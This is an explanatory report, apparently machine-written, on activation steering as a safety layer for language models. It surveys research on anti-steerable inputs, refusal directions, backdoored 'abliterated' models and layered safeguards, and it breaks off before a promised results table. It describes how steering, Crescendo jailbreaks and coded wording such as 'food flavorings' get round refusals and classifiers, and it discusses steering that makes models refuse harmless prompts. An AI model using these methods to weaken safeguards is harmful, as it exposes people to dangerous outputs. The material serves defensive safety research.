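# Unreliable Inference-Time Behaviour Controls as a Safety Layer for AI Models

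## What are activation steering and a safety layer?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. A developer adds a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state without changing its trained parameters (the weights). The right vector makes the model refuse harmful requests more often or flatter its users less. The method needs little data and adds almost nothing to running costs, which makes it appealing as an extra safeguard for a model that already has several. On average it usually shifts behaviour in the intended direction, but on some inputs it has no effect and on others it has the opposite effect. Whether such a control makes a deployed system safer depends partly on how it works alongside the other safeguards and partly on what people mean by "safety layer".

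### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how the model looks up a vector for each token, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a Meta model that steering researchers have used heavily, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

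The activations travel along what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. This additive structure makes steering possible. A developer who adds a vector at layer 13 performs the same operation as the layer itself, and later layers work on the total, with nothing to mark the part that came from outside. Whatever is added stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove what earlier ones had written.

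### Building and adding a steering vector

The usual method is Contrastive Activation Addition, introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). It starts with pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest and in as little else as possible. One of Braun's pairs concerns a preference for quick, small rewards. Both texts give a choice, labelled A and B, between ten dollars now and a hundred dollars after a week. One text ends with the letter for taking the ten dollars, and the other ends with the letter for waiting.

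The developer runs both copies through the model, records the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, and subtracts one from the other. A single difference contains the behaviour plus whatever else happened to separate the two copies, such as the letters themselves. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of that noise; Braun used 250 pairs for each vector. Write $a_i^{+}$ for the activation from the copy of pair $i$ that shows the behaviour and $a_i^{-}$ for the one that does not. With $N$ pairs, the steering vector is

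$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

and at run time the developer replaces each activation $a$ at the chosen layer with

$$a' = a + m\,v$$

where the multiplier $m$ sets the strength. A positive $m$ pushes towards the behaviour and a negative $m$ pushes away from it. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They found the layer by trying all of them (layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2) and kept the multiplier modest, because large values degraded the text.

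The paper illustrates steering with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When someone proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with the vector added at $m = 2$, but at $m = -2$ it said that it could not recommend such a diet. The refusal vector gives a better sense of the size of the effect. On 50 multiple-choice test questions, in the same format as those used to produce the vector, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 at $m = 1$ and 0.56 at $m = -1$.

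The vector $m\,v$ is the same for every input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation because the method does not account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context. A push that is strong enough for one prompt may be too weak for another. Braun, reviewing earlier experiments, reports that effects on individual inputs range from strong to negligible to counterproductive. An input is called anti-steerable if steering moves behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

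Several variants change where the vector comes from or when it applies. The earlier method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed the vector as the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. The best-known vector in safety work is the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from a chat model's activations suppresses its refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found more than one refusal direction. It computed directions from eleven sets of prompts, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4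 to 0.6 (identical directions would score 1), but they had nearly the same effect when used for steering. Strengthening any one of them raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts.

Another variant uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The developer finds a feature associated with refusal and holds it at a high value. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. At the stronger of the paper's two settings, refusals in the Wild Guard test set rose from 58% to 96% for unsafe prompts and from 6% to 68% for safe ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 36%. These results meet at most the first half of the standard in *REINS* (2026), which requires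 a steering method to produce the intended behaviour within its scope and to leave unrelated inputs alone.

Conditional steering aims at the missing half. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, build a second vector from harmful and harmless prompts and compare the model's activation with it. In simplified form,

$$a' = a + g(a)\,m\,v$$

where $g(a)$ is 1 if the match passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The approach is still in use; *PatchBench* (2026) includes it among the methods it tests. It spares many harmless prompts, at the price of a new way to fail, because a harmful prompt that misses the threshold gets no push at all.

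### The rest of the safeguard stack

A deployed model has other protections, and together they form its safeguard stack. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, a trade summary of Anthropic's practice, adds human review and action against accounts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also recommends monitoring a model's intermediate reasoning. When a user asks the model to encode or translate its answer, signs of harmful compliance may appear in the reasoning before they reach the answer.

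| Safeguard | What it reads | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, as the model processes it | Requests that the model has learned to decline |
| Activation steering | Nothing, unless a condition gates it | Harmful answers, where the push is enough to cause a refusal |
| Probe (a small classifier on activations) | The model's activations | Exchanges that leave a recognisable internal trace |
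| Text classifier | The request, the response, or both | Harmful text, before the model answers or before the user sees the answer |
| Reasoning monitor | Intermediate reasoning and plans for using tools | Harmful work that the final answer disguises |
| Access controls | Who is asking | Use by people without permission |
| Offline monitoring and human review | Past conversations | Repeated misuse, through warnings and account closures, but not the first harm |

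Text classifiers usually sit outside the model. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a separate moderation model that checks inputs and outputs, so that protection does not depend on the main model's refusals. A classifier that reads only the model's answer can miss harm. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, some attackers got models to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, so the answer looked harmless unless it was read with the request that set up the code. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange" classifier that reads the request and the answer together.

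The same system shows why counting stages can overstate protection. A probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a heavier set of classifiers. The system can tolerate more false alarms from the probe because a flag leads to a closer check, not a refusal. But requests the probe clears never reach the heavier classifiers, so a harmful request that it misses faces only one safeguard.

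When a classifier fires, the system can block the request or fall back to a weaker or safer model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a system that does both, notifying the user and sending the blocked request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Plain steering produces no flag or score to trigger either step, so an operator monitoring the system has no sign of which inputs the steering failed on, a problem engineers call silent failure.

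### Defence in depth

Nobody expects any of these safeguards to work every time. Defence in depth is the practice of using several, so that the system stays safe even if some fail. Nuclear plants, for example, back up reliable operation with surveillance and emergency plans. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) explain the idea with the Swiss cheese model, which they trace to a 2000 paper by James Reason. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions under which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

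The attraction is arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", states the claim exactly. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $q_i$, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

Dung and Mai consider two extremes. Ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion. If the ten always fail in the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, so the last nine add nothing. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred would then be more reliable than all ten together. Real stacks fall somewhere between these extremes, and the number of layers alone doesn't show where. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems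 that predict how their surroundings will change, therefore advises that layers should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority.

Reason's Swiss cheese model needs amending for steering because it assumes that a failure in one safety layer does not weaken the others. Steering can weaken other layers because it changes the model's internal activations, which trained refusals depend on and probes read. Steering in the wrong direction can therefore undo a refusal that would otherwise have happened.

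### Demands and failure on demand

Reliability engineering measures how often a safeguard fails by its probability of failure on demand, which is the share of demands on which the safeguard fails to prevent the harm. A demand is an occasion that calls for the safeguard. Here, it is an input that would lead to harm if nothing stopped it. Harmless questions are not demands, so how well a model handles them does not affect the measure.

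This failure rate is an average over harmful inputs, so it can hide very different patterns. A rate of 0.1 might mean that every harmful input has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, or that one input in ten always gets through and the rest never do. The per-input failure probability, which is the chance of failure on one particular input, distinguishes the two cases. The two safeguards work about equally well against careless users, but the second is close to worthless against someone who can search for an input that always gets through and then reuse it.

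The failure rate also depends on the kind of attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested the same steering setting on two kinds. The steered model failed to refuse about 4% of Wild Guard's single unsafe prompts. Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns, succeeded in 33% of attempts on average, compared with 56% without steering. A system prompt asking the model to consider safety did slightly better against Crescendo, at 29%, and barely changed the MMLU score. An assessor who took 4% as the control's failure rate would underestimate it about eightfold if attackers switched to Crescendo. Both the 4% and 33% figures measure the steered model as a whole, including its refusal training, so neither isolates the effect of steering.

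### Three senses of "count"

A team that says steering "counts as a safety layer" may mean any of three things.

Calling a control a safety layer may mean only that the control is switched on, which this report calls "use". Use is justified if the system does better with the control than without it, after the team has weighed the benign requests the control spoils and the ability the system loses.

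Calling a control a safety layer may mean that a safety assessment credits it with a stated amount of risk reduction, known as safety credit. This requires evidence of how well the control performs when it is needed, with the rest of the stack in place. In its 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are aimed at chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic describes the individual measures, analyses their effectiveness and then judges whether they are sufficient together. The process industries have strict formal criteria for giving such credit.

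The term may instead mean that people rely on the control, relaxing another safeguard or approving a release because it is there. Fable 5 is a clear example, though it uses classifiers, not steering. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5's added safeguards "enable us to safely release it for general use". If those safeguards did not work, the stated reason for the release would no longer hold.

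Even in a small stack, relying on one layer to decide whether the others run can let attacks through. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports a first design in which a classifier rated each request's risk and let those that seemed safe skip the other defences. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful test requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. An attack was roughly four times as likely to succeed on a cleared request as on one of the rest. Some of that gap may come from the requests themselves, since the classifier did not pick them at random. The later design applies its input defence to every request and checks every response.

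A made-up example shows how much the three senses can differ. Suppose a stack without steering lets through 100 of 10,000 harmful requests. The developer adds a refusal vector, which stops 30 of those 100 but lets through 10 others that the stack used to stop, so 80 now get through. If the effect on ordinary users is tolerable, the developer should leave the vector on.

Now suppose the developer's only evidence is a laboratory test in which the vector halved harmful answers from the bare model. An assessor who relied on that result would report 50 failures when there are 80. The vector does prevent 20 failures, but nobody has measured this, so the assessor has no basis for claiming any particular figure. Suppose also that the team loosens a text classifier to reduce false alarms because it trusts the extra layer, and that this lets 40 more demands through. The total is then 120, more than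 the 100 before steering was added, even though the vector works as well as it did before.

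## How much does the effect of steering vary from one input to the next?

The refusal vector in the made-up example prevented some failures and caused others. To measure both effects on a real model, researchers run each input with and without steering, and they need to know in advance which answer shows the behaviour. Both are easy with multiple-choice questions, which provide the most detailed evidence on how the effect varies between inputs.

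### Measuring the effect on one input

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Take a question with two answers, where $y^{+}$ shows the behaviour and $y^{-}$ does not. With steering at multiplier $m$, the model's leaning towards the behaviour on input $x$ is

$$D_m(x) = \text{logit}_m(y^{+}) - \text{logit}_m(y^{-})$$

Steerability is the change in this leaning per unit of steering strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, proposed the measure. They ran the questions at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The seven multipliers average zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope of the line is simply

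$$s(x) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m} m\,D_m(x)$$

A slope of 2 means that each unit of steering raises the leaning by two logits. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, and the anti-steerable fraction is the share of test inputs with a negative slope. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, which counts an input as anti-steerable if $D_1(x)$ is lower than $D_0(x)$, meaning that one unit of steering moved the model away from the behaviour.

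A behaviour's overall steerability is the average of the slopes for its individual questions, so it doesn't show how much those slopes vary. If the slope is 3 on 70 questions and −1 on the other 30, the behaviour scores 1.8, and the vector appears to work.

The anti-steerable fraction measures how often steering lowers $D$, not how often the model gives the wrong answer. With only two possible answers, the probability of the one that shows the behaviour is $1/(1+e^{-D})$. If steering lowers $D$ from 3 to 2, this probability falls from 95% to 88%, so the model still usually gives the intended answer even though the input is anti-steerable. Steering that raises $D$ from −3 to −1 moves the model in the right direction, but the probability only rises from 5% to 27%, so the model still usually gives the wrong answer. The failure rate can therefore be well above or well below 30% when the anti-steerable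 fraction is 30%.

### Forty behaviours, two models

Earlier work on steering had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues examined its effect on individual inputs across 40 datasets, using two chat models, Llama 2-7B-Chat and the larger Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model had written to test other models for personality traits and risky tendencies. They used 40% of each dataset to build a steering vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing.

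For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and included negative values. In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Some behaviours had a single broad cluster of slopes centred on a clearly positive value. Others, including the preference for quick, small rewards, had two clusters, and in some of these datasets one of the clusters was negative. When the slopes form two clusters, hardly any individual inputs have a slope close to the average.

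Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. The researchers had randomised whether "A" or "B" marked the answer showing the behaviour, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. Steering still worked better for one letter than for the other, and the favoured letter changed with the dataset. On questions about accepting changes to the model's goals, steering worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was "B", while on questions about the model's awareness of being a language model, it worked better when that answer was "A". Steering was similarly biased between "Yes" and "No", usually in favour of "Yes".

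These biases appeared even though the training data were balanced. Correcting the model's general preference for one answer letter does not remove them either, because that changes the preference and not how far steering shifts it. The biases explained a large share of the variance in steering's effect in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. Ordinary conversation has no answer letters, so these biases would disappear there, but the unexplained variance might remain.

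Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector keeps working when the prompt changes. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. To measure transfer, they divided the steerability of a vector built under one prompt by that of a vector built under the new one. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work under the others too, but less well on average, and the loss was greater for Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety controls because a refusal vector matters most on harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer, and its builders may have derived it from requests that the model already refuses.

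### Seven ways to build the same vector

Poor training examples could explain these results. If the pairs of texts bring out the behaviour only weakly, the averaged difference between them may miss it, in which case better examples would fix the vector. Braun and colleagues tested this on 36 datasets of the same kind, again using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat.

They wrote training prompts with at least one of three elements: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, and five worked examples at the start. This gave seven combinations. For each dataset and combination, they built a vector and tested it on 500 fresh samples at a multiplier of 1. The test questions always had the same plain format.

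All seven types of prompt moved the model towards the intended behaviour on average, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the type, steering shifted between 29% and 43% of all samples the wrong way. That share varied more between behaviours, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Even among the six most steerable datasets, where the mean effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 logits, 9.5% to 22.5% of samples shifted the wrong way. Among the six least steerable, about half did, and the average effect was negative with some prompt types.

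More data would not have helped much. In a thesis that extends the paper, Braun compares vectors built from small samples with a reference vector built from 500 pairs. For most datasets, 150 pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference, and the main experiment used 250 samples.

The seven vectors for a given behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but the same behaviours tended to be easy to steer with each of them. For many pairs of prompt types, the correlation between the vectors' effects across datasets was above 0.8. The correlations across individual samples were much weaker, and many were negative when one of the vectors was built from the five worked examples alone. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector as well as the input. A list of the inputs on which one refusal vector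 fails may not predict well where its replacement will fail, even if the two have the same average effect.

These percentages come from asking a 2023 model questions about personality, politics, ethics and risky tendencies, so the failure rate of a refusal vector on harmful requests could be higher or lower.

### Why some behaviours steer better

Both works trace the difference between behaviours to the geometry of the training activations. Directional agreement measures whether the individual pairs point the same way as the vector built from them. Write $\delta_i = a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}$ for the difference within pair $i$. The directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector:

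$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\delta_i, v)$$

Separability measures whether activations with and without the behaviour form distinct groups along the line of steering. Project every activation onto the line through the two group means, and let $\mu_{+}$, $\mu_{-}$, $\sigma_{+}^2$ and $\sigma_{-}^2$ be the means and variances of the projected groups. The discriminability index is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)}}$$

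To see how both work, suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096 and that a developer had three pairs of texts for each of two behaviours, one behaviour coherent and the other scattered.

| | Coherent behaviour | Scattered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Activations without the behaviour | (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) |
| Activations with the behaviour | (3, 1), (3.5, −1), (2.5, 0) | (3, 1), (−0.5, 2), (0.5, −3) |
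| Differences | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 0) | (3, 1), (−1, 2), (1, −3) |
| Steering vector | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine similarity of each difference to the vector | 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95, −0.45, 0.32 |
| Directional agreement | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Discriminability index | 7.3 | 0.9 |

For the coherent behaviour, the vector (3, 0) is close to the change each input needs. For the scattered behaviour, the average vector (1, 0) suits none of the three inputs well. The second input would need to move by (−1, 2) to show the behaviour, so adding (1, 0) moves it the wrong way along the first coordinate. The groups also overlap along the steering line. Two of the three activations with the behaviour lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as do all of those without it. An activation's position on that line is therefore weak evidence of whether the behaviour is present, and moving it along the line is an unreliable way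 to produce the behaviour.

Across the 36 datasets, higher directional agreement and higher separability were each associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable samples. Braun also divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector. This ratio is close to 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it grows as they cancel out. It centred near 2 for the most steerable datasets and exceeded 4 for the least steerable. The lengths of the differences varied by similar amounts in easy and difficult datasets, so Braun attributes the difficulty to inconsistent direction rather than incorrect magnitude. A single fixed vector cannot represent a behaviour that needs different changes on different inputs.

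This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a set of correlations on one model, as Braun acknowledges. One of the thesis's results also complicates it. Training prompts with an instruction produced much higher directional agreement than plain ones, often high enough that ten pairs gave a stable vector, yet those vectors steered no more reliably. This is probably because each pair differed by much the same instruction, so the differences pointed in a similar direction whether or not they captured the behaviour. A developer can use directional agreement to compare behaviours if the training prompts have the same form, but a high score obtained by changing the prompts is weak evidence that the vector will steer reliably.

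### Reading a behaviour and changing it

For less steerable behaviours, Braun trained linear classifiers on the activations and found directions that separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even where the groups overlapped along the steering line. This is only weak evidence that the activations encode these behaviours, because a classifier with 4,096 numbers per activation can almost always separate the 1,000 activations it was trained on. Still, a probe might be able to detect a behaviour that steering cannot control.

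A test from November 2026 found a gap of this kind when steering against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. A person who downloads one cannot easily tell whether the uploader also planted a backdoor. For the test, reported in *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering them.

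One direction came from six questions that Anthropic had published for building probes that detect backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. This comparison matters because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model and may disrupt a backdoor by accident. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor does not normally know the trigger.

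A direction can be good for detecting a behaviour and useless for controlling it. A probe can detect the behaviour from a difference in activations that merely accompanies it, but steering works only if later layers use that difference to produce the behaviour.

Harabor and colleagues also found that steering can degrade a model's writing in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks do not detect. This limits how far the earlier results can be trusted, because Tan and colleagues, like Braun and colleagues, measured the scores of two answer tokens, and those scores can shift as intended while the model's prose gets worse. A developer who wants to know how a vector affects a chatbot has to read the chatbot's output or have a grader read it.

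### Better directions and adjustable strength

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the same month, reports a more encouraging result. Each layer of a transformer has thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires on the current input. A neuron is thus a small steering vector that the model already has, with a strength that depends on context. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program with open-weight models, tested whether developers could use these vectors directly. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training anything. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

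The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), suggests why choosing neurons by their output may help. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John, so someone who chose it from that description would misunderstand what it does. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

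The backdoor test and the neuron studies are compatible. Harabor and colleagues used a direction meant for detection, whereas Shone and Dunlap chose vectors partly for their effect on the output. The tasks also differed, and a concealed behaviour is probably harder to steer than an open one. But matching trained methods is a modest standard if those methods go wrong on as many inputs as the vectors in the Llama 2 experiments did. A safety assessor would want to know how often neuron steering backfires as well as its average effect.

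Hewitt (2026) argues in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that vectors found by gradient descent, which adjusts the vector step by step until it produces the desired outputs, steer better than the mean difference and do less harm to text quality. But his experiments also give reason for caution about any vector. He trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards a third, unrelated task.

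These results undermine the assumption, built into linear measures such as steerability, that stronger steering produces more of the same behaviour. Hewitt trained his vectors to violate this assumption, so they show that this can happen, not how often it happens with an ordinary refusal vector. To the objection that his vectors are artificial, he replies that he sees no reason to consider mean differences more natural. Either way, testing a vector at one strength or on its own gives only weak evidence about how it will behave at another strength or in combination with other vectors.

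That lesson bears on methods that adapt the push to the input. Conditional steering turns a fixed push on or off. A finer method lets the strength vary continuously:

$$a' = a + (w \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $h$ is an activation that the model has computed for the current input, and $w$ is a second vector that determines how strongly to push. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and significantly improved its mathematics, largely by reducing its tendency to get stuck repeating itself. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to this form of steering, with a fixed direction and a variable strength. Training $w$, which the analysis calls a sensing vector, improved the results further.

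In principle, an adjustable strength could correct the effect on some anti-steerable inputs, since $w \cdot h$ can be negative and reverse the push. That works only if $w$ distinguishes those inputs from the rest, and it cannot help an input that needs to move in a different direction altogether. The mathematics result shows that adaptation can improve an average, but not whether it reduces the number of reversals on harmful requests. A method that uses many strengths also needs to be tested at all of them.

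Prompting is the simplest alternative to all of these methods, and it slightly outperformed feature steering in O'Brien and colleagues' multi-turn tests. Developers can also use them together, and Braun notes that earlier work combined steering with system prompts and with fine-tuning. But a vector that improves on an unprompted model may not improve one that already has a good prompt. A useful test is to add the vector to the prompted, fine-tuned model that the company plans to deploy, then count both the harmful answers it prevents and those it causes.

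### What a developer can predict before deployment

Before steering a model, a developer can use directional agreement and separability to make a reasonable guess about which behaviours will steer well, because both measures come from the training activations. Results from another model also help. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in Llama and in Qwen, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour, or on how the questions represent it, than on the model.

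Steering also seems to work better for simple behaviours. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, built vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few words associated with each behaviour. They worked very well for making the model write in capitals or speak oddly, but were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words cannot capture. This was one person's experiment on a laptop, but it fits the geometric account. Writing in capitals plausibly needs much the same change on every input, while refusing harmful requests and still answering similar harmless ones needs a change that depends on the input.

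Nobody has shown how to predict which inputs steering will fail on. The known biases towards certain answer letters do not carry over to open conversation. A developer also cannot simply label some inputs as difficult, because how well a sample responds to one vector is only weakly related to how well it responds to another. Descriptions of a direction may not help with prediction either. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, describes ten groups of three to five features with similar standard descriptions, although only one feature in each group steers a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all appear to concern blue. Researchers can tell them apart by studying each one on a known prompt, but this is hard to do for every request a deployed model receives.

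An operator also cannot simply measure the effect as requests arrive. Running a request with and without the vector shows whether the answer changed, but a classifier or human reviewer must still judge which answer is safer. The multiple-choice tests avoided this problem because they used answers marked in advance.

The developer can only forecast how common anti-steerable inputs will be. If 15 of 500 test inputs are anti-steerable, the developer can expect the same of about 2% to 5% of similar inputs. This forecast assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but people trying to get harmful answers have a reason to send different ones.

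## Can steering make a model less safe?

When a text classifier misses a harmful answer, the user gets the answer the model would have given anyway. Steering can make the model less safe, because on an anti-steerable input it may lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused. To find out how often this happens, researchers have steered models that already refuse most harmful requests and counted how many refusals were lost.

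### Random directions and harmless features

In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested steering with vectors that have no meaning. They drew 1,000 random directions for each of three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B), added them at the middle layer, and tested each one on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 answers that it had marked as harmful and agreed on 94.

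Random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The average was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen. Llama's rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% for those about sexual content or economic harm.

The added vectors were large, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the models misbehaved. In Llama the vector was three-quarters as long as a typical activation at that layer, and in the other two models it was half as long. But Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%, so a developer who tested only general ability would have noticed almost no change.

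Developers would not deploy a random vector, so Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire built to control the model. Average compliance was again 4.6%. Of these features, 817 overcame Llama's refusal of at least one of the 100 requests, and the worst did so for 35. Some of the most damaging features represented innocuous concepts such as brand identity. The features were applied at a later layer than the random vectors, so the two averages are not directly comparable. In a test on a single request, with both applied at the same layer and strength, the features produced compliance 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random vectors did.

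A feature that made the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse in one category of harm was often only slightly more likely than average to do so in another. A developer therefore learns little from screening a feature on a handful of requests.

### Steering towards ordinary traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested the kind of vectors that developers might use. They built mean-difference vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and hallucination, in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent each model the JailbreakBench requests, both as written and with two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals).

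Li and colleagues found that steering raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. They calculated the change by subtracting the rate without steering from the rate at a steering multiplier of 1.5.

Steering had larger effects when combined with jailbreaks. On plain requests, the average size of the change, up or down, was between 1.5 and 4.2 points depending on the model. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the average rose from 3.3 points on plain requests to 20.6 under one of the jailbreaks. That model refused a request about counterfeit money when Li and colleagues only steered it towards sycophancy or only used the jailbreak, but complied when they did both.

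The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction was a better guide. They compared this similarity with how quickly attack success changed as steering got stronger. Attack success tended to rise with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and fall with vectors that pointed along it. Under one of the jailbreaks, a straight line fitted to the nine vectors explained at least 85% of the variance ($R^2 \geq 0.85$) in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. On plain requests, it explained between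 61% and 92%. Nine points per line is not many, but the pattern held in most settings.

This suggests a repair, which is to remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

If the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, removing the part of $(3, -4)$ that lies along the refusal direction $(0, 1)$ would take out the $-4$, which pushes against refusal, and leave $(3, 0)$.

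The repair helped only a little, shrinking the average change in attack success by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. These are relative reductions, unlike the 57 and 50 above. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen under the jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest the repair did not help more because refusal probably involves more than one direction and because later layers may restore some of what the repair removed.

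Overlap with the refusal direction can hardly explain the damage that Korznikov and colleagues found. Their 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with that direction, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has an absolute similarity of about 0.016. Most likely, a refusal can be broken in at least two ways, by a moderate push directly against the refusal direction or by a large push in almost any direction, which disrupts the computation leading to the refusal. Low overlap with the refusal direction therefore doesn't prove that a vector is safe.

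In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used optimisation to find which direction to remove, rather than assuming they knew it. They looked for the direction whose removal best restored refusals, provided that the vector kept its intended effect and refusals of benign requests did not rise. The table gives attack success at a multiplier of 1, averaged over three traits and seven settings (plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak).

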